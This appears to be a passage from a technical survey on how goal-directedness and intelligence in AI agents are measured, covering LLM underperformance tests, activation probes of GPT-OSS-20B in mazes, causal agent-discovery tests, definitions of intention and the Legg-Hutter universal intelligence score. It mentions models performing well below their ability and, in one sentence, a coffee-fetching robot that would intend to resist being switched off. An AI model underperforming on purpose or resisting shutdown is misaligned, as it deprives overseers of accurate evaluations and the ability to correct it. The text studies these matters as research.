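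The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with some exceptions, in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in *Information Gathering* when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

One alternative explanation is that models get worse as a conversation grows longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than they had on the undivided task, so length was not the whole explanation.

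In a forum comment on *GDM paper*, a reader says that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test is already mostly saturated. Scores that close to the maximum leave little room to show whether later models are more goal-directed. Another reader agrees that the test seems saturated, and asks how *Information Gathering* can have a score when it seems to contain only one subtask. The simulation assumes that the model can pick the two tallest blocks from its own estimates, which is safe with five blocks but would not be in a harder task.

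The approach assumes that a short subtask requires less motivation than a long task, so performance on the subtask reveals the model's ability. A model that held back equally on both would appear to have little ability and full goal-directedness. The models must also understand how the subtasks fit together, because otherwise poor planning would count as not trying. According to the logs, they nearly always understood this, but in the three tasks that involved comparing configurations they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

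The score also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and to finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be consistently pursuing brevity, yet it could get the same low score for building towers as a model with no goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs of such an unstated attraction when they had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square. The model chose the best move less often in mazes that were larger or had more walls, which may reflect limited ability rather than a weaker goal. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

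Arghal and colleagues then placed a key in mazes that had no door to unlock. The model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. Scoring only whether the model reached the goal would have missed this behaviour. Even with the key among the target variables, the score would not show whether the key was one of the model's goals or the model mistakenly expected to need it. The researchers also probe the model's internal states to supplement their behavioural tests.

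## Goals read from internal states and from interventions

Behaviour alone could not show whether GPT-OSS-20B wanted the useless key or mistakenly expected to need it. An observer who can look inside the system or change the effects of its actions can gather more evidence. Several definitions of having a goal rely on one of these two methods.

### Internal states as beliefs

The definition in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* applies to a machine whose workings the observer knows. At each step the machine receives an input $i$ and moves from its internal state $m$ to a new state $m'$, possibly at random. Its output $\omega(m)$ depends only on its state.

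The observer then proposes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a decision problem with hidden states $h$, such as where the cheese is. The POMDP has a reward for each action in each hidden state and a model $\kappa(h',i \mid h,a)$, which gives the probability of the next hidden state $h'$ and input $i$ after action $a$ in hidden state $h$. The observer also proposes an *interpretation map* $\psi$ that translates internal states into beliefs. Under this interpretation, $\psi(h \mid m)$ is the probability that the machine gives to $h$ when it is in state $m$.

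The machine counts as an agent with this goal if its beliefs follow Bayes' rule and its actions are optimal for them. The consistency condition for beliefs covers every state $m'$ that the machine can enter from $m$ on input $i$:

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h',i \mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''} \kappa(h'',i \mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h \mid m)}.$$

The numerator is the probability, according to the old belief, that the hidden state becomes $h'$ and the input is $i$. The denominator is the probability of the input. The condition for actions is

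$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)),$$

where $\pi^*$ is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward in the proposed problem.

The hidden states and rewards need not exist anywhere in the machine or its surroundings. The beliefs must be consistent but can be wrong. A mouse that follows a misleading smell to an empty corner scores 0 on MEG, but under this account it can still count as looking for cheese.

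### A machine with two states

Suppose a mechanical mouse has two states, L and R. A smell of cheese from the left puts it in L, and a smell from the right puts it in R, whatever its state was before. It steps left in L and right in R.

An observer might propose that the cheese moves to a random side before every step and that the smell comes from the correct side 80% of the time. After a smell from the left, the probability that the cheese is on the left is

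$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

The answer is the same from either state, because the cheese's new position does not depend on its old one. So L can stand for "80% likely to be on the left" and R for "80% likely to be on the right". If stepping to the cheese earns $+1$ and missing it earns $-1$, stepping left in L has an expected reward of 0.6 and stepping right has $-0.6$. The mouse's steps do not affect where the cheese goes next, so the best immediate step is also the best overall, and both conditions hold.

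They also hold for other proposals about the same machine:

| Attributed model of the world | Belief in state L | Reward with / without cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese moves at random, smell is right 80% of the time | 80% left | +1 / −1 |
| Cheese moves at random, smell is right 99% of the time | 99% left | +1 / −1 |
| Cheese moves at random, smell is wrong 80% of the time | 80% right | −1 / +1 |
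| Cheese moves at random, smell is right 80% of the time | 80% left | 0 / 0 |
| Cheese never moves, smell is always right | certainly left | +1 / −1 |

In the third row the mouse steps left to avoid cheese that it believes is on the right. In the fourth it doesn't care, so every step is optimal. In the last row the mouse is certain that the cheese never moves, yet it changes its mind whenever the smell changes sides. The consistency condition allows this because a change of sides is impossible under that model, and the condition doesn't constrain impossible inputs.

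The condition does rule out some proposed interpretations. Suppose that the cheese never moves and the smell is right 80% of the time. A second smell from the left should then raise the probability that the cheese is on the left from 80% to about 94%, but the machine is still in L, and L can stand for only one belief. A mouse that keeps a running count of smells would satisfy the condition only with unlimited memory. If its counter stops at ten, the interpretation fails, even though the next smell from the left should change its belief by less than one part in a million. The definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes anything that reasons approximately.

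Inspecting the internal states does not distinguish the mouse with a reflex from the mouse that calculates, because the two-state machine is itself a mouse with a reflex towards the smell. A more elaborate deterministic machine with the same behaviour can be interpreted in all the same ways, because the observer can map its extra states to the same two beliefs. Knowing the internal states therefore lets an observer assign beliefs to them, but does not rule out any possible goals.

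### How attributed beliefs change over time

McGregor and colleagues work with the policy alone and ask how the attributed goals and beliefs should change as the agent acts. Their central concept is a *teleo-environment*, an environment that also produces a signal of success or no success at each step. The agent does not see the signal. Its attributed goal is to make success happen at least once, so the observer may attribute the teleo-environment $\varepsilon$ to the policy $\pi$ when

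$$P_{\varepsilon}^{\pi}(\text{success at least once}) \ge P_{\varepsilon}^{\pi'}(\text{success at least once}) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

Every policy has such an attribution, if only a trivial one in which success is impossible. A policy is provably the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. If a policy that randomises is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes. For a deterministic policy, the observer can always attribute the belief that any departure from it makes success impossible.

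McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, wants to recognise agents by their behaviour. The challenge seems answerable, because the theorem shows only that an attribution exists, and Orseau and colleagues' prior can give little weight to an attribution as long as the behaviour it explains. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions.

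Their result about change is less expected. Suppose an agent's goal is to succeed at least once. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9, and it then enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. If the first step fails, it enters room Y, where action B would bring its first success. The rooms look the same. Choosing A gives a 0.9 probability of succeeding at least once, and choosing B guarantees it. The best agent therefore acts as if it were in room Y, although an outside observer would put the probability of room X at 90%.

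In general, if $\pi$ is optimal for $\varepsilon$, then after any possible history the rest of $\pi$ is optimal for an updated version of $\varepsilon$. The observer updates $\varepsilon$ on everything the agent has observed and done, and assumes that success has not happened yet, whether or not it has. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*. Ordinary Bayesian updating also works if the observer first rewrites the teleo-environment so that success can happen only once.

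The result can fail for bounded agents, which McGregor and colleagues model by comparing a policy only with others in a restricted class. Their example is the absent-minded driver. In a simple version, a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home, but cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He takes the wrong exit if he always leaves the road and misses both if he always drives on. If he drives on with probability $p$ at each exit, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = \tfrac12$. Once he has passed the first exit, the updated attribution places his home at the next one. Always leaving would now get him home for certain, so his policy, which is still to toss a coin, is no longer optimal, even among policies without memory.

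The result holds whenever the class of policies is *closed under trajectory splicing*, meaning that if two policies belong to the class, so does the policy that follows one of them until a particular sequence of inputs and outputs has occurred and then switches to the other. The class of policies without memory fails this condition. For example, a driver who tosses a coin at the first exit and always leaves at the second needs memory to know which exit he has reached.

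### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right and moves as intended with probability $p = 0.75$, but otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

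$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.$$

An experimenter can change $p$ and $q$, let the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and see whether it chooses differently:

| $p$ | $q$ | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Mouse that adapts | Mouse with a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left | right |
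| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right | right |

The two mice behave identically in the first row, which is the only row an observer who never intervened would see. The mouse's decision rule for a single trial adapts, but its policy over all histories stays the same. The interventions expose parts of that policy that ordinary trials never reach.

To make the test formal, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is $p$, the mechanism of getting the cheese is $q$, and the mechanism of the mouse's choice is its decision rule. The experimenter varies one mechanism while holding all others fixed, and draws an arrow from it to the decision rule if the rule changes. In this example, the rule changes with both $p$ and $q$, so each has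 an arrow to it.

Further interventions show what the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops responding to the ice, then its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If instead the mouse's choice has no effect on where it goes, a mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese no longer has a reason to respond to $q$. Something that still responds, such as a lever mechanically linked to the cheese dispenser, is not making a decision. When one variable's response to another variable's mechanism persists under the first kind of intervention and disappears under the second, the algorithm labels the responding variable a decision and the other a utility.

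For this procedure, the experimenter must know beforehand which variables are events in a trial and which are the mechanisms behind them, and be able to measure and set both. The distinction matters because even a perfectly rational mouse will not respond if someone secretly moves the cheese once. Measuring a decision rule also takes many trials, strictly speaking infinitely many, after the mouse has finished learning.

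Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms correctly recover decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, mainly that every agent responds optimally to every change of mechanism, that it never switches between equally good rules without a reason, and that only decisions respond in the way just described. So the algorithms can locate the decisions in a system of rational agents, but they can't establish that a system is rational. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The optimality assumption is also needed to determine whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it. A mouse that wants to avoid cheese but reliably chooses the worse option would produce the same table, so the interventions alone show that cheese matters to the mouse but not whether it likes cheese.

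This test and the one based on beliefs classify the two-state machine differently. If its motor were rewired so that "left" moved it right, the machine would keep stepping as before, so it is not an agent under this test. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat *together with its creation process* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A frozen network that can read a description of its environment might still pass the test, since it could adapt to new information without changing its weights.

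### Intending an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related test for single actions. Under this test, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

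People often act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose that Alice pays 3 to donate to charity and gains 2 from helping people, 2 from looking generous and 2 from a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which is worth nothing to her. Donating is worth $6 - 3 = 3$. Keeping her money is worth only 2 if one benefit is guaranteed, but 4 if two are. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would make the alternative at least as good. Alice intends each of the three benefits because each belongs to such a set, but she does not intend to join the mailing list, which belongs to none. Finally, an agent does not intend an outcome in circumstances where it would have happened regardless.

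On this definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off before it has finished, because it could skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed. Intentions also depend on beliefs. If a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, not knowing it is his uncle, he does not intend that death.

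These ideas suggest two experiments with the useless key. One is to give GPT-OSS-20B the key at the start, which should stop its detours if it had intended to collect the key. The other is to make sure the model knows the key opens nothing, which should stop the detours if it wanted the key only as a means.

### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers have also looked for goals in a network's *activations*, the numbers that it computes in its intermediate layers. An early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, starts from a ratio:

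$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{near-optimal for a random reward function})}{P(\pi \mid \text{chosen at random})}.$$

A classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from both sources can estimate $G$. If it gives a policy a probability of 0.8 of coming from the first source, the estimate of $G$ is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. A variant compares policies for sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, with policies for dense ones, because sparse rewards should require looking further ahead.

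For language models, the researchers used sparse and dense training signals as a stand-in. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on a set of maths problems. Some copies learned from every token of a text and others from one random token. A classifier of the activations was then tested on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. It ranked the one-token, ten-token and every-token copies in the right order and was more than 70% accurate for the dense signal.

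This detects how a model was trained, but it doesn't show whether sparse training makes a model goal-directed. The classifiers also failed a test in a simpler taxi game. When the researchers altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed about the same. The researchers concede that they have no ground truth to check a classifier against.

Arghal and colleagues look for more specific content. In the maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. One probe took the activations from just before the model began to reason, together with the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time. Its best result was 75.7%, in 11 by 11 mazes, where a linear probe was right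 39.1% of the time. The non-linear probe identified 83 to 99% of the goal squares but also labelled neighbouring squares as goals. Its top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even in the largest mazes.

They then treated the decoded map as the model's beliefs and checked whether its moves were optimal given those beliefs. On average, 82.5% were. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a weak goal.

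That percentage is hard to interpret by itself. In a nearly open maze, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so nearly half of the mistakes would count as correct on a map with the goal in a random place. On the decoded maps, 88% of the mistakes count as correct in the most open mazes in which the model made any, which is well above half, but only 37% do in the densest. The real maze also accounts for the moves slightly better than the decoded one in nearly every condition. The decoded maze does better when each move is judged against several likely positions of the agent and goal, but using more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

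Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% by guessing. But it got the first five moves all right more often using activations from before reasoning, 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for independent guesses. The map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the layout of the maze towards the next move.

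### Whose idea of a goal a probe finds

A probe learns from labels that its designer chooses. The maze probe's labels marked only the square that the prompt had named as the goal, so the probe could not have discovered an attraction to keys. Finding the square in the activations also does not show that reaching it is the model's goal, since a model instructed to avoid the square would need to represent it too. A powerful enough probe might also work out the answer itself from whatever information about the maze the activations contain.

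Arghal and colleagues partly answer the worry about powerful probes. If their plan decoder were solving the maze itself, larger decoders should do better, but after the agent had reasoned, a two-layer decoder beat a four-layer one, and a one-layer decoder still predicted the next move 50.6% of the time. They also made the decoder predict all ten moves at once so that it could not base later moves on its earlier predictions. This safeguard is weaker than it seems, because paths often continue in a straight line and a decoder that has identified the first direction can repeat it.

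Another defence of probes is that they can show a designer's idea to be wrong. For example, the linear probe largely failed, and the non-linear one recovered the walls poorly. Behavioural measures depend just as much on a list of candidate goals, and a designer can train probes for rival goals and compare them.

The most direct reply is to change what the probe reads and see whether the model acts differently. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing activations with those from a maze with the agent or the goal in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, at either the tokens that describe the maze or the token just before the model's answer. Changing a single layer at the kind of token where the probes had found the map had no effect. The information is present there, but these experiments do not show that the model uses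 it there to choose its moves.

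## Whether one agent is better than another

When people agree on the environment and the utility function, the better agent is the one whose policy has the higher value. For example, a mouse that always goes to the cheese is better at getting it than one that goes to it 80% of the time.

Even then, the answer can depend on how much future rewards count. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give an example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). One agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 at every step. Another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 at each, and earns 1 at every step after that. After 100 steps the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at step 640, and after 1,000 steps it leads by 936 to 900. With discounted rewards, the second agent has the higher value only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.998.

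A single environment can also reward bad reasoning. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player gets a note only by saying yes. At the thirteenth note, a sensible player says yes, and the questioner shoots him for it. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

An agent can also succeed in one environment without being able to respond to it. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that for every deterministic agent and deterministic environment, some other agent earns exactly the same reward while ignoring everything it observes. The second agent performs the same actions that the first would take in that environment, in the same order. It would probably fail in any other environment, so a general comparison of agents has to cover many environments.

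### Pareto dominance

The most cautious way to compare agents across many environments is to call one better only if it is never worse. Write $V_\mu^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, with reward as the utility. A policy $\pi'$ *Pareto dominates* $\pi$ over a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments if

$$V_\mu^{\pi'} \ge V_\mu^{\pi} \ \text{ for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}, \quad\text{and}\quad V_\mu^{\pi'} > V_\mu^{\pi} \ \text{ for at least one.}$$

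A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it. Suppose that three mice run in two mazes and find the cheese with these probabilities:

| Mouse | Maze 1 | Maze 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Mouse A dominates mouse B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, and the same is true of B and C, so the definition does not rank those pairs.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI, his theoretical agent, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, but this does not mean that it would do well in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start without the knowledge of the roads that a purpose-built driving system has.

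Leike and Hutter later showed that Pareto optimality does not set AIXI apart, because *every* policy is Pareto optimal over that class. Suppose some policy $\pi'$ seems to dominate $\pi$. The two must then choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Say $\pi$ goes left at step 3 and $\pi'$ goes right. Consider an environment that produces the observations and rewards of that history whatever the agent does. If the agent goes left at step 3, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it gets 0 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\pi$ earns a discounted return higher by $0.81 + 0.729 + \ldots = 8.1$ in this environment, so $\pi'$ does not dominate it.

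Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because, for any rival, each policy has one in which it does better. This is true of an agent that does nothing as well as of AIXI. Buddy environments are computable even when $\pi$ is not, because a program for one needs to store only a finite history and a single action. They are also very simple, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments too.

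### The Legg-Hutter score

If no policy dominates another, a general ranking has to weigh success in some environments against failure in others. Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is a weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

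Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The formula has no separate term for the goal because each environment's rewards already define one. A maze that rewards finding cheese is a different environment from the same maze with a reward for avoiding the cheese.

The set $E$ contains every computable environment in which the total reward can never exceed 1. This limit keeps the values finite without a discount factor. Legg and Hutter want to avoid discounting because it limits how far ahead an agent looks. With $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, an agent looks only about 20 steps ahead, and for any such horizon, some task requires a longer one.

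The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for the environment. Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58. With these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do well on average. The weight depends on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty, so a complex environment gets a low weight even if it is easy because every action earns full reward.

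*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number sequence is weak support for that appeal, because it shows only which answer examiners accept. Weights that favour complex environments would give high scores to different agents, so the preference for simplicity is part of the definition, which does not justify it.

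The score ranks simple agents in a plausible order. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks very low because it only plays chess. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. An agent that remembers two steps ranks higher still because it can learn, for example, that alternating between two actions brings reward.

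Looking ahead also helps an agent. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Climbing and then sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting for two steps, but an agent that considers only its next reward never deliberately climbs.

AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Legg and Hutter are unsure how human beings would score, since human brains are specialised for human senses, and suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

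Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing the agent in environments generated by random programs. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test, which they note is not straightforward because the score is computable only in the limit.

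### How a change of machine reverses a ranking

Kolmogorov complexity depends on a choice of universal machine, and so does the score. Suppose that one environment gives a total reward of 1 for always turning left and nothing for always turning right, and that another does the opposite. On one machine their complexities are 3 and 5 bits, and on a second machine they are 5 and 3. One mouse always turns left, the other always turns right, and they do equally well in all other environments. These two environments then contribute the following amounts to their scores:

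| Machine | Weight of "left pays" | Weight of "right pays" | Left-turner | Right-turner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Second | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

The left-turner ranks higher on the first machine and the right-turner on the second, though neither mouse has changed and the complexities differ by only two bits. The invariance theorem allows this because it only limits how far each weight can change, and changes within that limit can reverse a ranking.

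The theorem does guarantee that a large enough lead survives a change of machine. If translating programs between two machines takes at most $c$ bits in either direction, each weight changes by a factor of at most $2^c$. An agent that leads on one machine must therefore also lead on the other if its weighted advantages add up to more than $2^{2c}$ times those of its rival. The required ratio is 16 when $c = 2$, which is more than the left-turner's 4-to-1 advantage, and $2^{200}$ when $c = 100$.

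Only Pareto dominance would guarantee that two policies rank the same way on every machine, and no policy dominates another over all computable environments. For any two policies that behave differently, some universal prior ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. A prior can favor either policy by giving nearly all its weight to one "buddy environment", which rewards that policy's behavior and not the other's.

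Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

### Bad universal machines

Leike and Hutter show how large the effect can be, using a discounted version of the score in which every value lies between 0 and 1. Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*, which deters an agent from departing from a chosen policy $\pi$.

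The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and adds an environment that behaves exactly as that prior predicts while the agent follows the policy $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever, a condition called hell. The ordinary prior keeps a share of the weight set by a small number $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the added environment has about 99% of the weight. An agent that departs from $\pi$ can expect at most 0.0099 in reward, so it keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

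The agent never learns that this belief is wrong. While it follows $\pi$, the added environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations equally well, so their relative weights never change. The agent could find out that there is no hell only by departing from $\pi$, which it avoids because of this belief. If $\pi$ predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly and the agent earns 1 for each correct bit, AIXI with this prior earns a third of the possible reward, although tossing a coin would earn half on average.

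It follows that AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest score that any policy gets. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can also come arbitrarily close to the highest score under a suitably chosen version of the score.

A rigged score can even depend almost entirely on one action. Suppose an environment with a weight of 0.999 gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. AIXI and every policy that starts with the same action then score below 0.001, while all other policies score above 0.999.

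Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which all policies tie if the agent lives for a fixed number $m$ of steps. Every program on this machine begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each step, and the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions at each step whose bit is 1. So for every program in which going left leads to cheese, there is an equally long one in which going right does. These advantages cancel, so neither action is better.

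They say that people should regard these machines as unnatural, but it is hard to exclude them by a rule. One proposal is to allow a machine only if it can run an ordinary machine's programs with a short translator, and the ordinary machine can run its programs with another. For the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the translator in one direction needs at most 7 bits. The translator in the other direction needs roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the ordinary machine, $\varepsilon$ and $\pi$, and $\pi$ can have a very short description, such as "do nothing". The rule also requires first choosing the ordinary machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried weighting each machine by how easily the others can simulate it and looked for weights that would stay stable under this process, but no such weights exist.

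One standard in the literature does not depend on the machine. A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the average gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero over time. AIXI fails this test, but a variant with extra exploration passes. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because at each step it compares the policy only with what is still possible. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal if it does as well as possible inside it. The variant that passes also has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

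### Rewards, punishments and a symmetric score

A condition on the machine can still exclude some absurd rankings. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows negative rewards, so that an environment's total reward lies between $-1$ and 1. Every environment $\mu$ then has a *dual* $\bar\mu$, in which all rewards change sign. Every agent $\pi$ also has a dual $\bar\pi$, which acts as $\pi$ would if every reward it received had the opposite sign.

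They call a machine symmetric if each environment is exactly as complex as its dual. To build one, they take an ordinary machine and make every program start with a keyword that says whether to reverse the signs of the rewards. On a symmetric machine,

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its negative and must be 0. This applies to agents that do nothing, always turn left or always turn right. The reversal between the two mice disappears because every environment that rewards turning left has an equally simple counterpart that punishes it.

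This is an improvement, but the ranking can still depend on the choice of machine. Suppose one mouse learns from rewards only in the light and another only in the dark. Both can have positive scores, but a machine that makes lit environments simpler can put the first mouse ahead, while a different machine can favour the second. A symmetric machine could also swap actions, as in Leike and Hutter's tie, and every policy would then score 0.

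Alexander and Hutter think the score's dependence on the machine may be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone interested in chess, for example, could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. The score then becomes a family of measures, each for a stated purpose.

### Environments as voters

Some of the difficulty comes from combining rewards of different sizes. Alexander avoids this by comparing two agents directly and treating environments as voters. Each deterministic environment votes for the agent that earns more there, or for a tie. The size of the difference does not matter, so an advantage of 10,000 counts the same as one of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by arguing that every environment has a counterpart that differs only in having all rewards multiplied by 10,000.

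Majority voting is not a good way to count these votes. Suppose that three agents earn the following rewards in three mazes:

| Agent | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Agent A beats agent B in two out of three mazes, B beats agent C in two, and C beats A in two, so none of the three is best.

*Arrow's impossibility theorem* gives a general reason for this. It concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking. If there are finitely many voters, and a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's preferences always decide. Alexander's three candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equally intelligent". The theorem does not apply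 to the Legg-Hutter score, which uses the sizes of rewards as well as their order.

With infinitely many voters there are other solutions, as Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972. These rely on an *ultrafilter*, which is a list of the sets of voters that are large enough to win. If the environments are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the list has to obey four rules:

- The empty set does not win.
- If a set wins, so does every larger set that contains it.
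- If two sets win, so does the set of environments that they share.
- For every set, either it or its complement wins.

The simplest example is the list of all sets that contain environment 7. It obeys all four rules, but it makes environment 7 a dictator. The list of all simple majorities breaks the third rule. Among three mazes, the majorities {1, 2} and {2, 3} share only maze 2, which is not a majority.

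An ultrafilter without a dictator is called *free*. In a free ultrafilter every finite set loses, so any set that leaves out only finitely many environments wins. The rules do not determine whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered environments win, but one of the two sets must. If the even numbers win, either the multiples of four or the remaining even numbers must win, and so on without end.

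Agent A is then better than agent B if the set of environments in which A earns more is on the list. Alexander proves that for any two agents, exactly one of three things is true: A is better, B is better, or they are equal. The ranking also has no cycles. If A earns more than B throughout one set on the list and B earns more than C throughout another, then A earns more than C in every environment the two sets share. By the third rule, the shared set is also on the list, so A is better than C.

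### What the voting method can prove

Alexander chose this method because it lets him prove how changing an agent affects its rank. One theorem is about a simple kind of team, an agent that waits for its first observation and then acts as one member if the observation is even and as the other if it is odd. The theorem is that if A is better than A′ and B is better than B′, then the team of A and B is better than the team of A′ and B′.

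This sounds obvious, but it fails for averages. Suppose that the first observation tells a chess player which colour it has, and that a team uses its first member for White and its second for Black:

| Player | Score as White | Score as Black | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A′ and B′, each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

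A and B are the better players on average, but their team has each of them play only its weaker colour. Alexander lists as an open question whether the Legg-Hutter score has the team property. The table suggests it does not, because that score is also a weighted sum, and an agent's behaviour after one first observation does not constrain its behaviour after a different one.

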